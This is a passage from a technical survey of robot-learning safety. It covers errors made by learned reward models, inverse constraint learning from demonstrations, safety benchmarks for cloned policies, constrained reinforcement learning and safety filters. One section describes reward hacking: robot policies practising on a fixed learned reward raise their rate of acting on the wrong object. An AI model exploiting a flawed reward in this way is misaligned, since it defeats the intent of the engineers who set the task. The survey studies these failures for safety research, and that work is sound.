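- **Broken constraints.** General-purpose models reported a fall after a drop or failed release 10 to 36 points more often than they did overall. After a placement in the wrong destination, the difference was at most 4 points. Robometer managed 19 points, but no specialized model detected more than half of these errors.
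- **Lost achievements.** Robometer detected 55% of these falls and RoboReward none. The falls came from only seven attempts, so the percentages are rough.
- **Hidden views.** Reduced views made 24 of 26 evaluators less accurate, and none had a way to report that it couldn't judge. Six of the seven general-purpose models reported progress in 55% to 99% of comparisons where the camera showed nothing relevant. However, the prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as answers. When the same models scored whole videos, their scores stayed nearly constant.

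On attempts that included a setback or ended unfinished, 17 of the 27 evaluators also gave scores that usually correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with actual progress. But the typical difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05, so this is weaker evidence than the errors on particular setbacks.

Placing an object in the wrong basket is probably harder to detect than dropping it, because the grasp, movement and release can all be perfect. Detecting the mistake requires comparing the basket with the instruction.

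### What if a robot practices on a flawed score?

A wrong score does limited harm if an engineer uses it only to sort recordings. It can do more harm when a robot practices to maximize it, because practice reinforces any behavior that scores well, even when the score is wrong. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the harder a policy optimizes against a reward model, the more accurate the model has to be.

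*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a policy practices on a fixed learned reward. Practice could raise both the success rate and the rate at which the robot acted on the wrong object.

These results are compatible because a robot can fail in more than one way. Suppose it brings the right cup in 20% of attempts, the wrong cup in 10%, and nothing in the remaining 70%. If the reward model gives the full reward for either cup, practice can eliminate the attempts that bring nothing, but the reward doesn't favor the right cup. If it does eliminate them, and right and wrong deliveries keep their original ratio, the robot will bring the right cup in 67% of attempts and the wrong one in 33%. Both rates more than triple, so an engineer who tracked only success could easily miss the increase in wrong deliveries.

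A fixed reward can't correct itself when the policy finds such a weakness. People could review new attempts and retrain the reward model on its mistakes, but that would require some of the labeling work the model was meant to save.

### The case for recording bad behavior

In *Good embodied reward models need bad behavior data* (2026), Tian, Wu and Bajcsy argue that successful demonstrations are not enough to train good reward models. Liang, Lin and colleagues report that in their tests on a real robot, learned reward models gave too much credit to behavior that human evaluators rejected. Some of it was unsafe, and some only superficially resembled the task.

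Robometer's results support the argument, since adding failed attempts to its training data improved its ranking of new ones. Constructed failures are easier to produce but cover fewer kinds of failure. Changing a video's instruction can teach a model that putting a pepper in a pot is not cleaning the pot, but it may not teach the model what a spill looks like, because every video still shows a competent robot.

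Wang, Niu and colleagues therefore collected 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, including real mistakes. Annotators marked 418 periods of error, such as empty grasps and drops, and the target score falls during each. A model trained on this data estimated progress more accurately than SARM, an earlier method, on both tasks. But every recording ends in success, so the dataset covers only mistakes that the robot or its operator recovered from.

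Training on real failures doesn't fully solve the problem either. VLAC-Cut, whose training data included failures and recoveries, had the best balance on setbacks among specialized single-camera models. But it still gave success-level scores to half of the 34 failures in the false-credit test and detected only 15% of lost achievements.

As with *CUPID*, the labels matter as much as the recordings. Annotators can mark the two trips over the laptop as bad behavior only after someone has decided that the route is bad even when nothing spills.

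### Do reward models make the same mistakes as clones?

Behavior-cloned policies and reward models can both learn the wrong cue from successful examples that lack variety. Chen, Hou and colleagues saw π0.5 reach smoothly for the wrong object. Many reward models would give credit for those reaches, because they respond more strongly to how well the robot places an object than to where it places it.

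Some reward models, like some cloned policies, make little use of the instruction. Liang, Lin and colleagues scored the same moment of a video under two instructions, one for the full task and one for a part the robot had already finished. The finished part should score higher. General-purpose models scored it higher in 68% to 90% of comparisons, but four versions of Robo-Dopamine, a specialized comparison model, did so in only 29% to 38%.

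A clone carries the cup over the laptop about 2% of the time, as the operators did, but training on a reward can make a rare bad choice common. If every delivery gets a full score minus a penalty for slowness, the robot learns to take that route every time.

Reward models are easier to correct than clones. An engineer can test a new instruction on old videos without moving a robot, whereas changing a clone's route usually takes new demonstrations. Adding "without passing over the laptop" to the task might lower the score of the straight route. But the model would have to detect a broken constraint in an otherwise successful delivery, which is the kind of error that evaluators in the survey found hardest to detect.

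## How can unstated safety rules be inferred from demonstrations?

An engineer must think of a rule such as "without passing over the laptop" before adding it to a reward model's instructions. Inverse constraint learning (ICL) instead tries to infer such rules from opportunities that demonstrators chose not to take. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) compares a household robot with a friend who makes toast in your kitchen. You wouldn't think to tell the friend not to break the plates, and the same unstated rule would apply if you asked them to wash the dishes.

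### How does a limit differ from a penalty?

The laptop penalty fitted to the 100 cup demonstrations is worth about 2 m of extra carrying, so a robot would cross the keyboard to avoid a longer detour. A limit, or *hard constraint*, has no such exchange rate. The robot's problem becomes

maximize total reward, subject to c(state, action) ≤ 0 at every step

where c is positive for anything forbidden. If every route to the far side crosses the laptop, the robot doesn't deliver the cup.

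In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) argue that a self-driving car must avoid collisions outright, rather than weigh them against a faster trip. They also point out that a learned penalty is hard to transfer to a task with a different reward, because the demonstrations don't show whether a movement avoided the penalty or improved the rest of the reward. But a hard limit can be stricter than what the operator wants. An operator who would carry a cup over a keyboard to save a 50 m walk has only a strong preference against doing so, but a robot with a hard limit would take the walk.

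### A cheaper path that nobody took

The method of Chou and colleagues assumes that the learner is given the demonstrator's reward, the dynamics, and the start and end of each trip. If the demonstrator took the allowed path with the highest reward, any path with a higher reward between the same points must break an unstated rule. A left-hand trip with the cup is 2.0 m long and the straight route is 1.5 m. Since shorter routes have a higher reward here, the straight route must enter a forbidden area.

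People don't always take the cheapest path. The right-hand trips are 2.2 m long, and treating them as optimal would imply that the left-hand route is forbidden, although 60 operators used it. The method therefore allows a tolerance δ, and infers that a path breaks a rule only if

cost(path) < cost(demonstration) / (1 + δ)

With a 10% tolerance, a right-hand trip rules out only paths shorter than 2.0 m, which include the straight route but not the left-hand one.

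A real arm could take infinitely many paths, so the method samples the more efficient ones by *hit-and-run sampling*, which treats a whole path as one point in a space with many dimensions. From a starting path, it picks a random direction, moves a random distance that way without leaving the set of more efficient, physically possible paths, and repeats. With enough repetitions, the samples spread evenly over that set.

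An integer program then looks for a map of the forbidden area. It divides the space into cells and gives each cell a value of 0 if it is safe and 1 if it is forbidden, under two conditions:

- the values along every demonstration add up to 0
- the values along every cheaper path add up to at least 1

Many maps may satisfy both conditions. To find which cells are certainly forbidden, the program marks one cell at a time as safe and searches for a map that still satisfies both. If none exists, that cell must be forbidden.

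Knowing that a long path breaks a rule does little to locate the forbidden area. If the straight route crosses ten cells that no demonstration entered, learning that it breaks a rule excludes only one of the 1,024 ways to label those cells safe or forbidden, the one in which all ten are safe. The method therefore also changes only short stretches of a demonstration. If the changed path breaks a rule and enters only one new cell, that cell must be forbidden.

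Chou and colleagues show the benefit on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden area. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible maps. Four demonstrations alone reduce these to 256, and adding the lower-cost paths leaves 3. No further demonstration could separate those three, because no task on this grid has a lower-cost path that enters only one of the two cells still in doubt.

The method also has a more general, proven limit. If the robot moves at most 2 cm per time step, the method can prove that a point is forbidden only if it lies within 2 cm of the forbidden area's edge. Any path that goes deeper also passes through this border, so the border alone is enough to explain why nobody took that path. In the cup example, the method could prove that the laptop's edge is forbidden, but not the middle of the keyboard. Assuming that neighboring cells usually have the same status lets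 the method infer that the middle is forbidden too, but without the guarantee.

A grid also becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) therefore assume that the allowed or forbidden region has a simple shape, such as a box, and search for its dimensions. They tested this on a simulated seven-joint arm with limits on the gripper's position and tilt, like those that would keep a robot bringing someone a cup from getting too close or spilling it. The method recovered the limits almost exactly from seven computer-generated demonstrations, and somewhat less accurately from five that a person gave in virtual reality. For a simulated drone with 12 state variables, it recovered limits on rotation speed from two demonstrations. All these demonstrations were chosen to be informative,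 and the method needed more in a simpler test with random ones.

### The rule that makes the demonstrations likeliest

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the strict logic of cheaper paths with probabilities. They keep the maximum entropy model, in which a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward, and ask which constraint C would make the N demonstrations most probable:

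P(demonstrations | C) = (product of exp(reward) over the demonstrations) / Z(C)ᴺ

if no demonstration breaks C, and 0 otherwise. Z(C) is the sum of exp(reward) over the paths that C allows. The rewards are fixed, so the best constraint is the one that makes Z smallest without excluding a demonstration. In other words, it removes the paths that people would have been most likely to take if they were allowed to.

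In the cup example, suppose the reward is −2.28 per meter and nothing else.

| Route | Predicted with no rule | Predicted with the straight route forbidden | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 21% | 61% | 60% |
| Right | 13% | 39% | 38% |
| Straight | 66% | 0% | 2% |

The rule makes each of the 98 detours about 2.9 times as likely, and all 98 together more than 10⁴⁵ times as likely. But it gives each of the two trips over the laptop a probability of zero, so the product of all 100 demonstrations' probabilities is zero and the method rejects the rule.

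Without further restrictions, the most likely constraint forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by starting with no constraints and forbidding one state, action or feature at a time, each time choosing the one that excludes the most probability mass. They stop when another constraint would barely improve the fit to the demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related approach that penalizes larger constraint sets.

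On a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the method found most of the true constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban. In a second test, the researchers first recorded people crossing an empty space and inferred the reward from those walks. Then 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor of that space. The method detected the obstacle but also marked three places outside it.

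Recording demonstrations in an empty scene first is a good way to get the reward that ICL needs. Operators could carry the cup across the empty table, which would show how strongly they avoid longer paths and whether they veer left because of the camera. Any change in their paths after a laptop is added would then be due to the laptop.

Later methods deal with spaces too large to list. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on Scobee and Sastry's formulation. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), methods in this line train a function that scores whether each action is allowed. These methods alternate between improving a policy under that function and adjusting the function, until the policy matches the expert's.

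### What if somebody broke the rule?

Two careless operators out of 100 can therefore prevent a rule from being inferred, even if the other 98 followed it. The strict integer program has the same problem, because the straight route would have to be both entirely safe and partly forbidden. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method needs demonstrations with no violations, and suggest relaxing this requirement.

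Some softer versions relax a different assumption, that people take the lowest-cost safe path. In a probabilistic version of the grid method, each cell has a probability of being forbidden, and a path with a slightly lower cost than the demonstration is treated as only possibly breaking a rule. Chou and colleagues used it on recordings of people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated a path as certain to break a rule if it cost at least 10% less than the person's, and lowered that probability to zero as the costs became equal. The error was larger than in any of their other experiments. The 2019 method can also leave some lower-cost paths unexplained if no box accounts for all of them. Both changes allow for people who take needlessly long routes, but they still treat everything in a demonstration as safe, so the two trips over the laptop would still mark the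 keyboard as safe.

A model that allows for rule-breakers would keep the rule. Suppose that 3% of operators ignore it and choose as if the laptop were not there, while the rest always obey it. The model then predicts 60% left, 38% right and 2% straight, which fits the counts perfectly, as does the penalty of 4.54 from maximum entropy IRL. But if the only way around the laptop were 3 m longer than the way over it, the penalty would predict that 91% of trips cross the keyboard, while the rule would predict 3%. The original recordings can't show whether the operators have a firm rule or a strong preference, but a few recordings with a long detour could.

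### Why one task forbids too much

Kim and colleagues treat constraint learning as a game between two players. The first trains a policy to collect as much of the known reward as possible under the current constraint. The second looks at the policies trained so far and chooses the constraint that penalizes them most compared with the expert:

c = the constraint with the largest average of [J(π, c) − J(πᴱ, c)]

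J(π, c) is the total that policy π accumulates under constraint c, and πᴱ is the expert's policy. The players take turns until no constraint separates the policies from the expert's by much. The second player forbids high-reward behavior that the expert did not choose.

In the single-task version, the learned policy has to be at least as safe as the expert on average, so the expert doesn't have to be perfect. In the cup example, the operators moved the cup above the laptop on 2% of trips, and the policy could spend as much time there as they did.

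A single task gives the second player too much freedom. Policies usually try a wide variety of actions during training, so they visit many states that the expert didn't, and forbidding all of those states separates the policies from the expert very well. A constraint learned only from cup deliveries might forbid the corner of the table where the stapler is, because the expert never took a cup there. The robot could then still deliver cups, but it couldn't fetch the stapler.

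The remedy is to learn one constraint from several tasks. Each task has its own reward and policy, but all the policies must obey the same constraint. If operators also fetch staplers and wipe the table, their recordings show that the corner is safe. The learned constraint still forbids the space above the laptop as long as the operators avoid it in every task, including those where crossing it would have helped.

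Identifying the true constraint completely would take a huge number of tasks. Kim and colleagues show that one set of sufficient conditions requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, or 500 for 100 states and 5 actions. The experts must also be optimal, and the constraint must prevent each one from earning a higher reward. They consider complete identification unrealistic, so they prove a weaker result, that a robot can be nearly as safe and successful as the experts on average if new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. The number of training tasks needed for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

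Engineers can also choose more informative tasks. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that picks start and goal positions so that the next demonstration reduces uncertainty about the constraint. For the cup, it might pick two positions whose shortest connecting path crosses the corner of the laptop.

Kim and colleagues tested the game on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, with a speed limit in one experiment and a position boundary in another. The learned constraints converged to the true ones, but the researchers had restricted each learned constraint to a linear function of the correct variable. When they added noise to the expert's actions, the method no longer recovered the constraint exactly, although the resulting policy outperformed the noisy expert and was just as safe.

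Their harder test was a maze whose walls the robot could walk through for a penalty. The learner saw expert demonstrations of ten tasks, each with its own start and goal, but never received the true penalty. Learning from all ten together approximately recovered the walls. Learning from one task produced false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then averaging them or taking their maximum also failed. The experts in all these experiments were policies trained with the true constraint, so the demonstrations didn't reflect the habits of human operators.

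### Forbidden, or already too late?

Even perfect demonstrations may not reveal the rule the demonstrator had in mind. Suppose an arm is carrying the cup toward the laptop at 1 m/s, can't turn aside, and can brake at 2.5 m/s². It needs 1²/(2 × 2.5) = 0.2 m to stop. If the laptop is 0.15 m away, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the cup will pass over the keyboard whatever the arm does. Control engineers use the term *backward reachable tube* for the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failures themselves.

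Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning (ICL) can recover the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, called the backward reachable tube, instead of the failures alone. A demonstrator who never fails never enters the tube. Someone trying to avoid only the failures therefore behaves the same as someone trying to avoid the whole tube, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two.

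The rest of the proof compares how often an unconstrained learner and the expert visit each state s:

c(s) = log(learner's visits to s / expert's visits to s)

This is infinite wherever the learner goes and the expert never does. If the learner goes everywhere and the expert goes everywhere except the tube, the forbidden set is exactly the tube. Real demonstrations rarely cover every safe state, so the forbidden set can also include safe states the expert never visited. Combining several tasks makes full coverage more plausible.

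The tube's size depends on the robot. An arm that can brake at 10 m/s² needs only 5 cm to stop from 1 m/s, so its tube is smaller. If it used the constraint learned from the weaker arm, it would unnecessarily keep 20 cm away at that speed. Using the stronger arm's constraint on the weaker arm can also be safe, provided that the weaker arm plans ahead with its own dynamics and starts braking earlier. If it only checked whether its next position was allowed, it would brake too late.

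Qadri and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated car driving around a circular obstacle while disturbances pushed it off course. They applied the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues to about 200 demonstrations from each of two versions of the car, one with roughly twice the control over its speed and steering. The constraint learned from the less agile car covered a larger area, and both constraints resembled the tubes that a standard solver computed from the true obstacle. Qadri and colleagues note that earlier ICL studies often used agile robots, for which the tube and the failures nearly coincide.

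This weakens the argument that a rule transfers to new robots better than copied actions do. The same ambiguity arises with the table's edge, which operators might avoid because they dislike the edge itself or because they expect the cup to fall. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. The overlap should approximate the true failure states, but they have not tested this yet.

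### Learning without unsafe data

In the game between policy and constraint, the policy has to practice under constraints that are still wrong, so it may break the real rule. That is acceptable in a simulator, but not on a real robot that could damage something nearby, such as a laptop. ICSDICE, an earlier method, avoids practice by learning from a fixed dataset, but that dataset has to include behavior that may break the rule, which a person or robot has to produce.

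*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presents a method that needs only safe expert demonstrations. The method first trains a dynamics model on these demonstrations, then uses two kinds of evidence.

The first comes from the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*, which hold at the best allowed solution of a constrained problem. Leaving out the dynamics, they are

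gradient of reward = λ × gradient of c, with λ ≥ 0 and λc = 0

Suppose moving the cup 1 cm closer to the laptop would increase the reward. If the operator is already doing as well as the rules allow, a constraint must be preventing that move, and λ measures how strongly. The condition λc = 0 means that a constraint can restrict the operator only where the path reaches the constraint's boundary, where c = 0. Training penalizes constraints that violate these conditions along the demonstrations.

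The second kind of evidence extends the idea of paths that score better than the demonstrated one. The method takes a short stretch of a demonstration, randomly changes the actions, and predicts the result with the learned dynamics. It scores the result by adding the reward along the way to an estimate of the reward still to come. If the changed version scores better than the original, the method treats it as an example of breaking the rule. In the cup example, a left-hand trip that cut the corner over the keyboard would score better because it is shorter. No robot would have to carry out that trip for the method to use it.

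If the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact, every better-scoring version must break the constraint in at least one step. Training raises c on average over the whole stretch, which goes further than the proof supports, but Zhang and colleagues report that a large share of the states in the selected stretches were forbidden.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden areas, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.71 for the new method and 0.43 for ICSDICE. When a planner used the learned maps, the share of time steps that broke the rule fell in every maze, for example from 17.4% to 4.2% in one with a single obstacle.

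The researchers also tested five tasks with simulated walking and running robots. The new method learned its constraints from 50,000 steps of expert data, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 steps of worse behavior. They then trained policies on recorded data, leaving out the steps the learned constraint marked as unsafe. Average violations were 35% to 97% lower than with ICSDICE. The policies earned more reward than ICSDICE on two tasks and less on the other three.

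When the researchers already knew the form of the constraint and only had to locate a boundary, one demonstration was sometimes enough. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, they estimated the boundary at −2.98, and its true position was −3. For another robot with a boundary at −3, they estimated −2.05, probably because its demonstrations were further from optimal.

The method relies on the dynamics model's predictions in the forbidden area, where the model has no data because safe demonstrations never go there. This may matter little for an arm moving through empty air above a keyboard, but it could matter a lot if the forbidden action is pressing hard on a glass, because the model's training data include no breaking glass. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence among the method's limitations, along with the need to adjust the weights of the training terms for each environment.

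### What the methods take for granted

All of these methods assume that the same rule applies in every demonstration. Their other requirements differ.

| Method | What the learner needs | Demonstrators | Largest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper paths (Chou and colleagues) | Cost, and a simulator or model of the dynamics | Safe, and within a set percentage of optimal | Simulated 7-joint arm and 12-variable drone |
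| Likeliest rule (Scobee and Sastry) | Reward and a finite map of states | Noisily rational, with no violations | 9-by-9 grid, and 16 people walking |
| Multi-task game (Kim and colleagues) | A reward for each task, and practice | Safe on average, but not necessarily optimal | Simulated four-legged robot in a maze, ten tasks |
| No unsafe data (Zhang and colleagues) | A smooth reward function | Safe, and no small change would improve on them | Five tasks with simulated walking and running robots |

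Every method in the table needs a known reward, because different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behavior. If the reward leaves out something the operators care about, the learner can mistake that preference for a prohibition. Suppose the camera favored the right-hand route so strongly that all 100 operators took it. With a tolerance below 10%, the cheaper-path method would label the left-hand route as forbidden, although nobody would mind if the robot used it. Inferring constraints from large robot datasets is even harder, since they usually come with a short instruction and no reward.

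Kim and colleagues describe an alternative by Lindner and colleagues that doesn't need a known reward. It lets the robot use only mixtures of the experts' demonstrated behaviors and treats everything else as unsafe. Kim and colleagues object that such a robot can't generalize meaningfully and may do very badly at a new task.

Knowing the reward also isn't enough to identify what the rule is about. In the mazes and most of the other tests, the forbidden area stayed in one place. As with the inferred rewards for the cup, a rule about the middle of the table would fit the recordings just as well as a rule about the laptop. Recording more tasks on the same table wouldn't distinguish the two rules, because the laptop would be in the middle each time.

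## Do large cloned policies keep unstated safety rules?

Behavior cloning doesn't infer constraints, so a cloned policy can learn an unstated rule only by copying operators who followed it. Operators seem to be careful. In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) wrote ten safety rules for simulated household tasks, such as keeping a stable grip on an object until its release. On RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tasks, human demonstrators broke a rule in 0.73% of the cases where one applied, and the policies broke one in 6.6%. On LIBERO, the rates were 0.10% for demonstrators and 0.8% for policies. A human reviewer confirmed all 81 violations that the software had flagged in the demonstrations.

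The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much caution the policies lost, because all the demonstrations succeeded while the policies often failed. The policies' failed attempts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per opportunity as their successful ones.

### How a clone loses its operators' caution

In a familiar scene, a clone keeps a rule as long as its movements stay close enough to the operators'. Suppose the operators always keep the cup 5 cm clear of the laptop, and the clone's path differs from theirs by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The cup will pass over the laptop's edge on about 0.6% of trips. If the operators had left only 2 cm, that would rise to about 16%. A person with an unsteady hand would leave more room, but the clone copies the operators' margin no matter how inaccurate its own movements are.

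Once the cup is too close to the laptop, the cloned policy may not have learned to recover. If operators nearly hit the laptop and pull back on one trip in 200, there is a 61% chance that 100 recorded trips contain no such recovery.

The usual measures of progress don't show whether a policy keeps unstated safety rules. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeVLA-Bench* that training minimizes errors in the robot's actions or final position, and success checks often ignore how hard the robot pressed or what it knocked aside.

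Many rules also matter most in scenes that nobody recorded. Operators who clear the table before they start never show how to move around a child's hand. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies in simulated scenes with added hazards and less room to move. All five became less safe as the scenes grew harder, and these changes reduced safety more than ordinary rewording of the instructions did.

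### Can better demonstrations make a clone safer?

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, added a measure of damage to two household simulators. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses some when it suffers too much force, heat, cold or liquid. For force, the loss at each step is

damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0)

where the threshold is the load the object can take and Λ sets how quickly it breaks beyond that. An egg has a lower threshold than a saucepan. People set these values by hand.

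The researchers showed operators the objects' health scores during some demonstrations but not others. A policy cloned from all the demonstrations wiped a countertop successfully every time, but every object's health stayed above 95 in only 35% of attempts. Policies trained on the demonstrations with visible scores, or only on demonstrations with little damage, were safer across the five tasks.

They then tested two kinds of policy on a real robot arm that had to shelve a cereal box and pour water near a laptop. Policies trained on demonstrations without visible scores completed 70% of attempts and behaved unsafely in 75%. Policies trained on the low-damage demonstrations completed 75% and behaved unsafely in 15%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. Besides being filtered for low damage, the second training set could include demonstrations by operators who had seen the scores. Still, the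 cloned policies evidently copied much of the extra care without any representation of damage.

### What do safety benchmarks count?

Fan and colleagues check existing benchmark tasks for eight kinds of violation. Among other things, a robot breaks a rule if it

- presses on something with more than 200 newtons
- moves a bystander object by more than 5 mm
- tilts a carried object by more than 15°
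- lets an object slip down by 2 cm in its grip.

Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack. The benchmark also scores the severity of the worst violation from 0 to 1. For a contact force of F newtons, the severity is (F − 200)/200, capped at 1, so 201 newtons scores 0.005 and 500 newtons scores 1.

Fan and colleagues tested 18 policies on LIBERO. Fifteen of them succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, but broke at least one rule in 18% to 28%. A small test on a real arm found violations in 4 of 26 successful attempts.

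These thresholds may not match what an operator would mind. A 5 mm nudge could be harmless to a salt shaker but serious for a full glass at the table's edge. On one task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule, which suggests that the task or the rule needs changing. Moderate changes to the thresholds had little effect on the policies' ranking.

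The gap between success and safety can be much larger with stricter scoring. Balaji and colleagues ran NVIDIA's GR00T on their tasks without task-specific fine-tuning. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts but did so without any damage in only 4%.

None of these four benchmarks measures how close a robot comes to a person. Fan and colleagues used scenes without people, and Lyu and colleagues list human–robot interaction as future work. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a robot would keep a knife away from a coworker's face.

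### Are more successful policies safer?

Results differ between the benchmarks. The table shows how often policies succeeded and how many of those successes included a violation. The RoboCasa365 figures come from Fan and colleagues, and those for RoboTwin, another simulator, come from Lyu and colleagues.

| Tasks | Policy | Success | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa365 | GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43% | 46% |
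| RoboCasa365 | GR00T-N1.6 | 54% | 46% |
| RoboCasa365 | PRTS | 64% | 47% |
| RoboCasa365 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 82% | 46% |
| RoboTwin | ACT | 32% | 38% |
| RoboTwin | Diffusion Policy | 34% | 29% |
| RoboTwin | RDT | 40% | 25% |
| RoboTwin | OpenVLA-OFT | 48% | 13% |

On RoboCasa365, success nearly doubled while the share of unsafe successes stayed the same. On RoboTwin, the more successful policies were also much safer. Lyu and colleagues conclude that safety depends largely on a policy's perception and motion control. That is plausible for their scenes, because they placed hazards close to the robot's path, where a more precise policy would hit fewer of them. They report the same trend among further policies, including π0 and π0.5, but give exact overall figures only for the four in the table.

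Huang, Huynh and colleagues found opposite trends on two benchmarks using the same set of rules. They divided violations by the number of opportunities to break a rule, so that a policy couldn't look safe by doing very little. On LIBERO, more successful policies had fewer violations per opportunity. On RoboCasa365, there was a weak trend in the opposite direction, but it was based on only five policies and could easily be due to chance.

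The study's most informative comparison tested the same model, GR00T-N1.5, at two stages of training. It succeeded in 17.8% of attempts after general pretraining and 54.7% after further training on demonstrations of the tasks, but its violations stayed at about 0.05 per opportunity.

Although the average held steady, unstable grasps fell from 0.044 to 0.025 per opportunity, while failures to get an object or liquid into its container rose from 0.038 to 0.082. Better training may reduce violations that also make the task fail, such as dropping a cup, but have little effect on those that don't, such as scraping a cabinet on the way. The rise in container failures fits this explanation less well, though it is based on fewer opportunities than the overall rate.

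### Training with a limit on violations

Engineers can also give a cloned policy explicit safety costs and let it practice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this with SPOC, a household robot policy pretrained on expert demonstrations. They used *constrained reinforcement learning*, which solves

maximize J(π), subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for every rule i

J is the average task reward, Cᵢ is the average total cost of breaking rule i, and bᵢ is the highest average cost the designers will accept. Because the limit applies to an average, it allows some violations. If each crossing of the laptop had a cost of 1 and the limit were 0.02 per trip, the robot could cross the laptop on 2% of trips, as often as the operators did.

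The designers supplied the safety rules as two costs. The first is 1 when the robot moves or turns an object too far in a single step and 2 when it does so to several objects. The second protects the robot's hardware, since the original policy repeatedly ran into walls and other fixed structures. Neither cost would penalize a robot for spilling coffee on a laptop, as long as the laptop didn't move.

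After practice in simulated homes, the policy's total violation cost was 83.58% lower than that of FLaRe, the best earlier method, and its task success was 3.85% higher. FLaRe also used reinforcement learning but had no safety costs, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of adding them. The improvement persisted under new lighting, materials and colors, but these changes don't affect which action is right.

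*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticizes methods of this kind for trading safety against reward throughout training, which can leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. It instead trains a network to estimate which states still allow the robot to avoid failure. Training then maximizes task reward within those states and teaches recovery near their boundary. A vision-language model scores safety against a written rubric, so nobody has to label the cost of each step. Across five benchmarks, the paper reports 57% lower safety cost on average and a success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's.

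Training on a real robot could cause the damage that the costs are meant to prevent, so *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA inside a *world model*, a network that predicts future images from the robot's actions. *SafeDojo* also predicts the risk of collision.

A policy can also learn from pairs of its own attempts. Fan and colleagues collected 1,600 attempts by π0.5 and formed 607 pairs in which both attempts started from the same state and succeeded, but only one was safe. Training the policy to prefer the safe attempt raised the share of attempts without a violation from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. A success score couldn't have taught this preference, because both attempts in each pair would have received the same score.

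### Overriding unsafe actions

A *safety filter* leaves the policy unchanged and checks each action before the robot executes it. If V estimates how far a state is from unavoidable failure, and δ is a small safety margin, the rule is

- execute the policy's action if V(predicted next state) > δ
- otherwise execute a fallback action.

The arm carrying a cup toward the laptop at 1 m/s needs 0.2 m to stop. At 20 commands a second, it moves 0.05 m per command. When it is 0.22 m from the laptop, it can still stop in time. One more command at full speed would leave it 0.17 m away, too close to stop in time, so the filter has to brake at 0.22 m.

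*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds explicit constraints while a VLA is running, without retraining it. Hu, Liu and colleagues prefer this to SafeVLA's approach because training alone leaves safety dependent on a policy's probabilistic output.

V is hard to calculate when the danger is a spill, because engineers rarely have an exact model of how liquids move. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) use a world model that compresses each camera image into a *latent state*, a list of 544 numbers in one experiment. They train V and the fallback policy on futures the world model predicts, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything to learn them.

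An engineer usually supplies the rule by specifying which states count as failures. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user supply it while the robot is working, by providing an image of the situation to avoid. When the laptop is moved, a new photograph could replace the old rule without retraining.

The filter depends on its latent states to distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. If the world model encodes a full cup and an empty one as the same latent state, the filter must either block harmless trips with the empty cup or permit dangerous ones with the full cup. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three ways of using safety labels: training a classifier on the finished latent states, including the labels when training the world model, and training a separate encoder for safety. All three require someone to have labeled the relevant danger.

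A world model can also make confident but false predictions about situations it hasn't seen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that the filter can then miss a failure. Careful demonstrations make this worse because they contain few examples of failure.

### Written rules

People can also state safety rules in words and have a language model apply them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether general-purpose models recognize unsafe situations and instructions. They also tested *constitutions*, which are lists of rules that the model consults when it judges a case. People or a language model can write these rules. The researchers then amended the rules automatically, partly by considering counterfactual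 cases. This can bring the model's judgments closer to the benchmark's answers and tends to make the rules more general.

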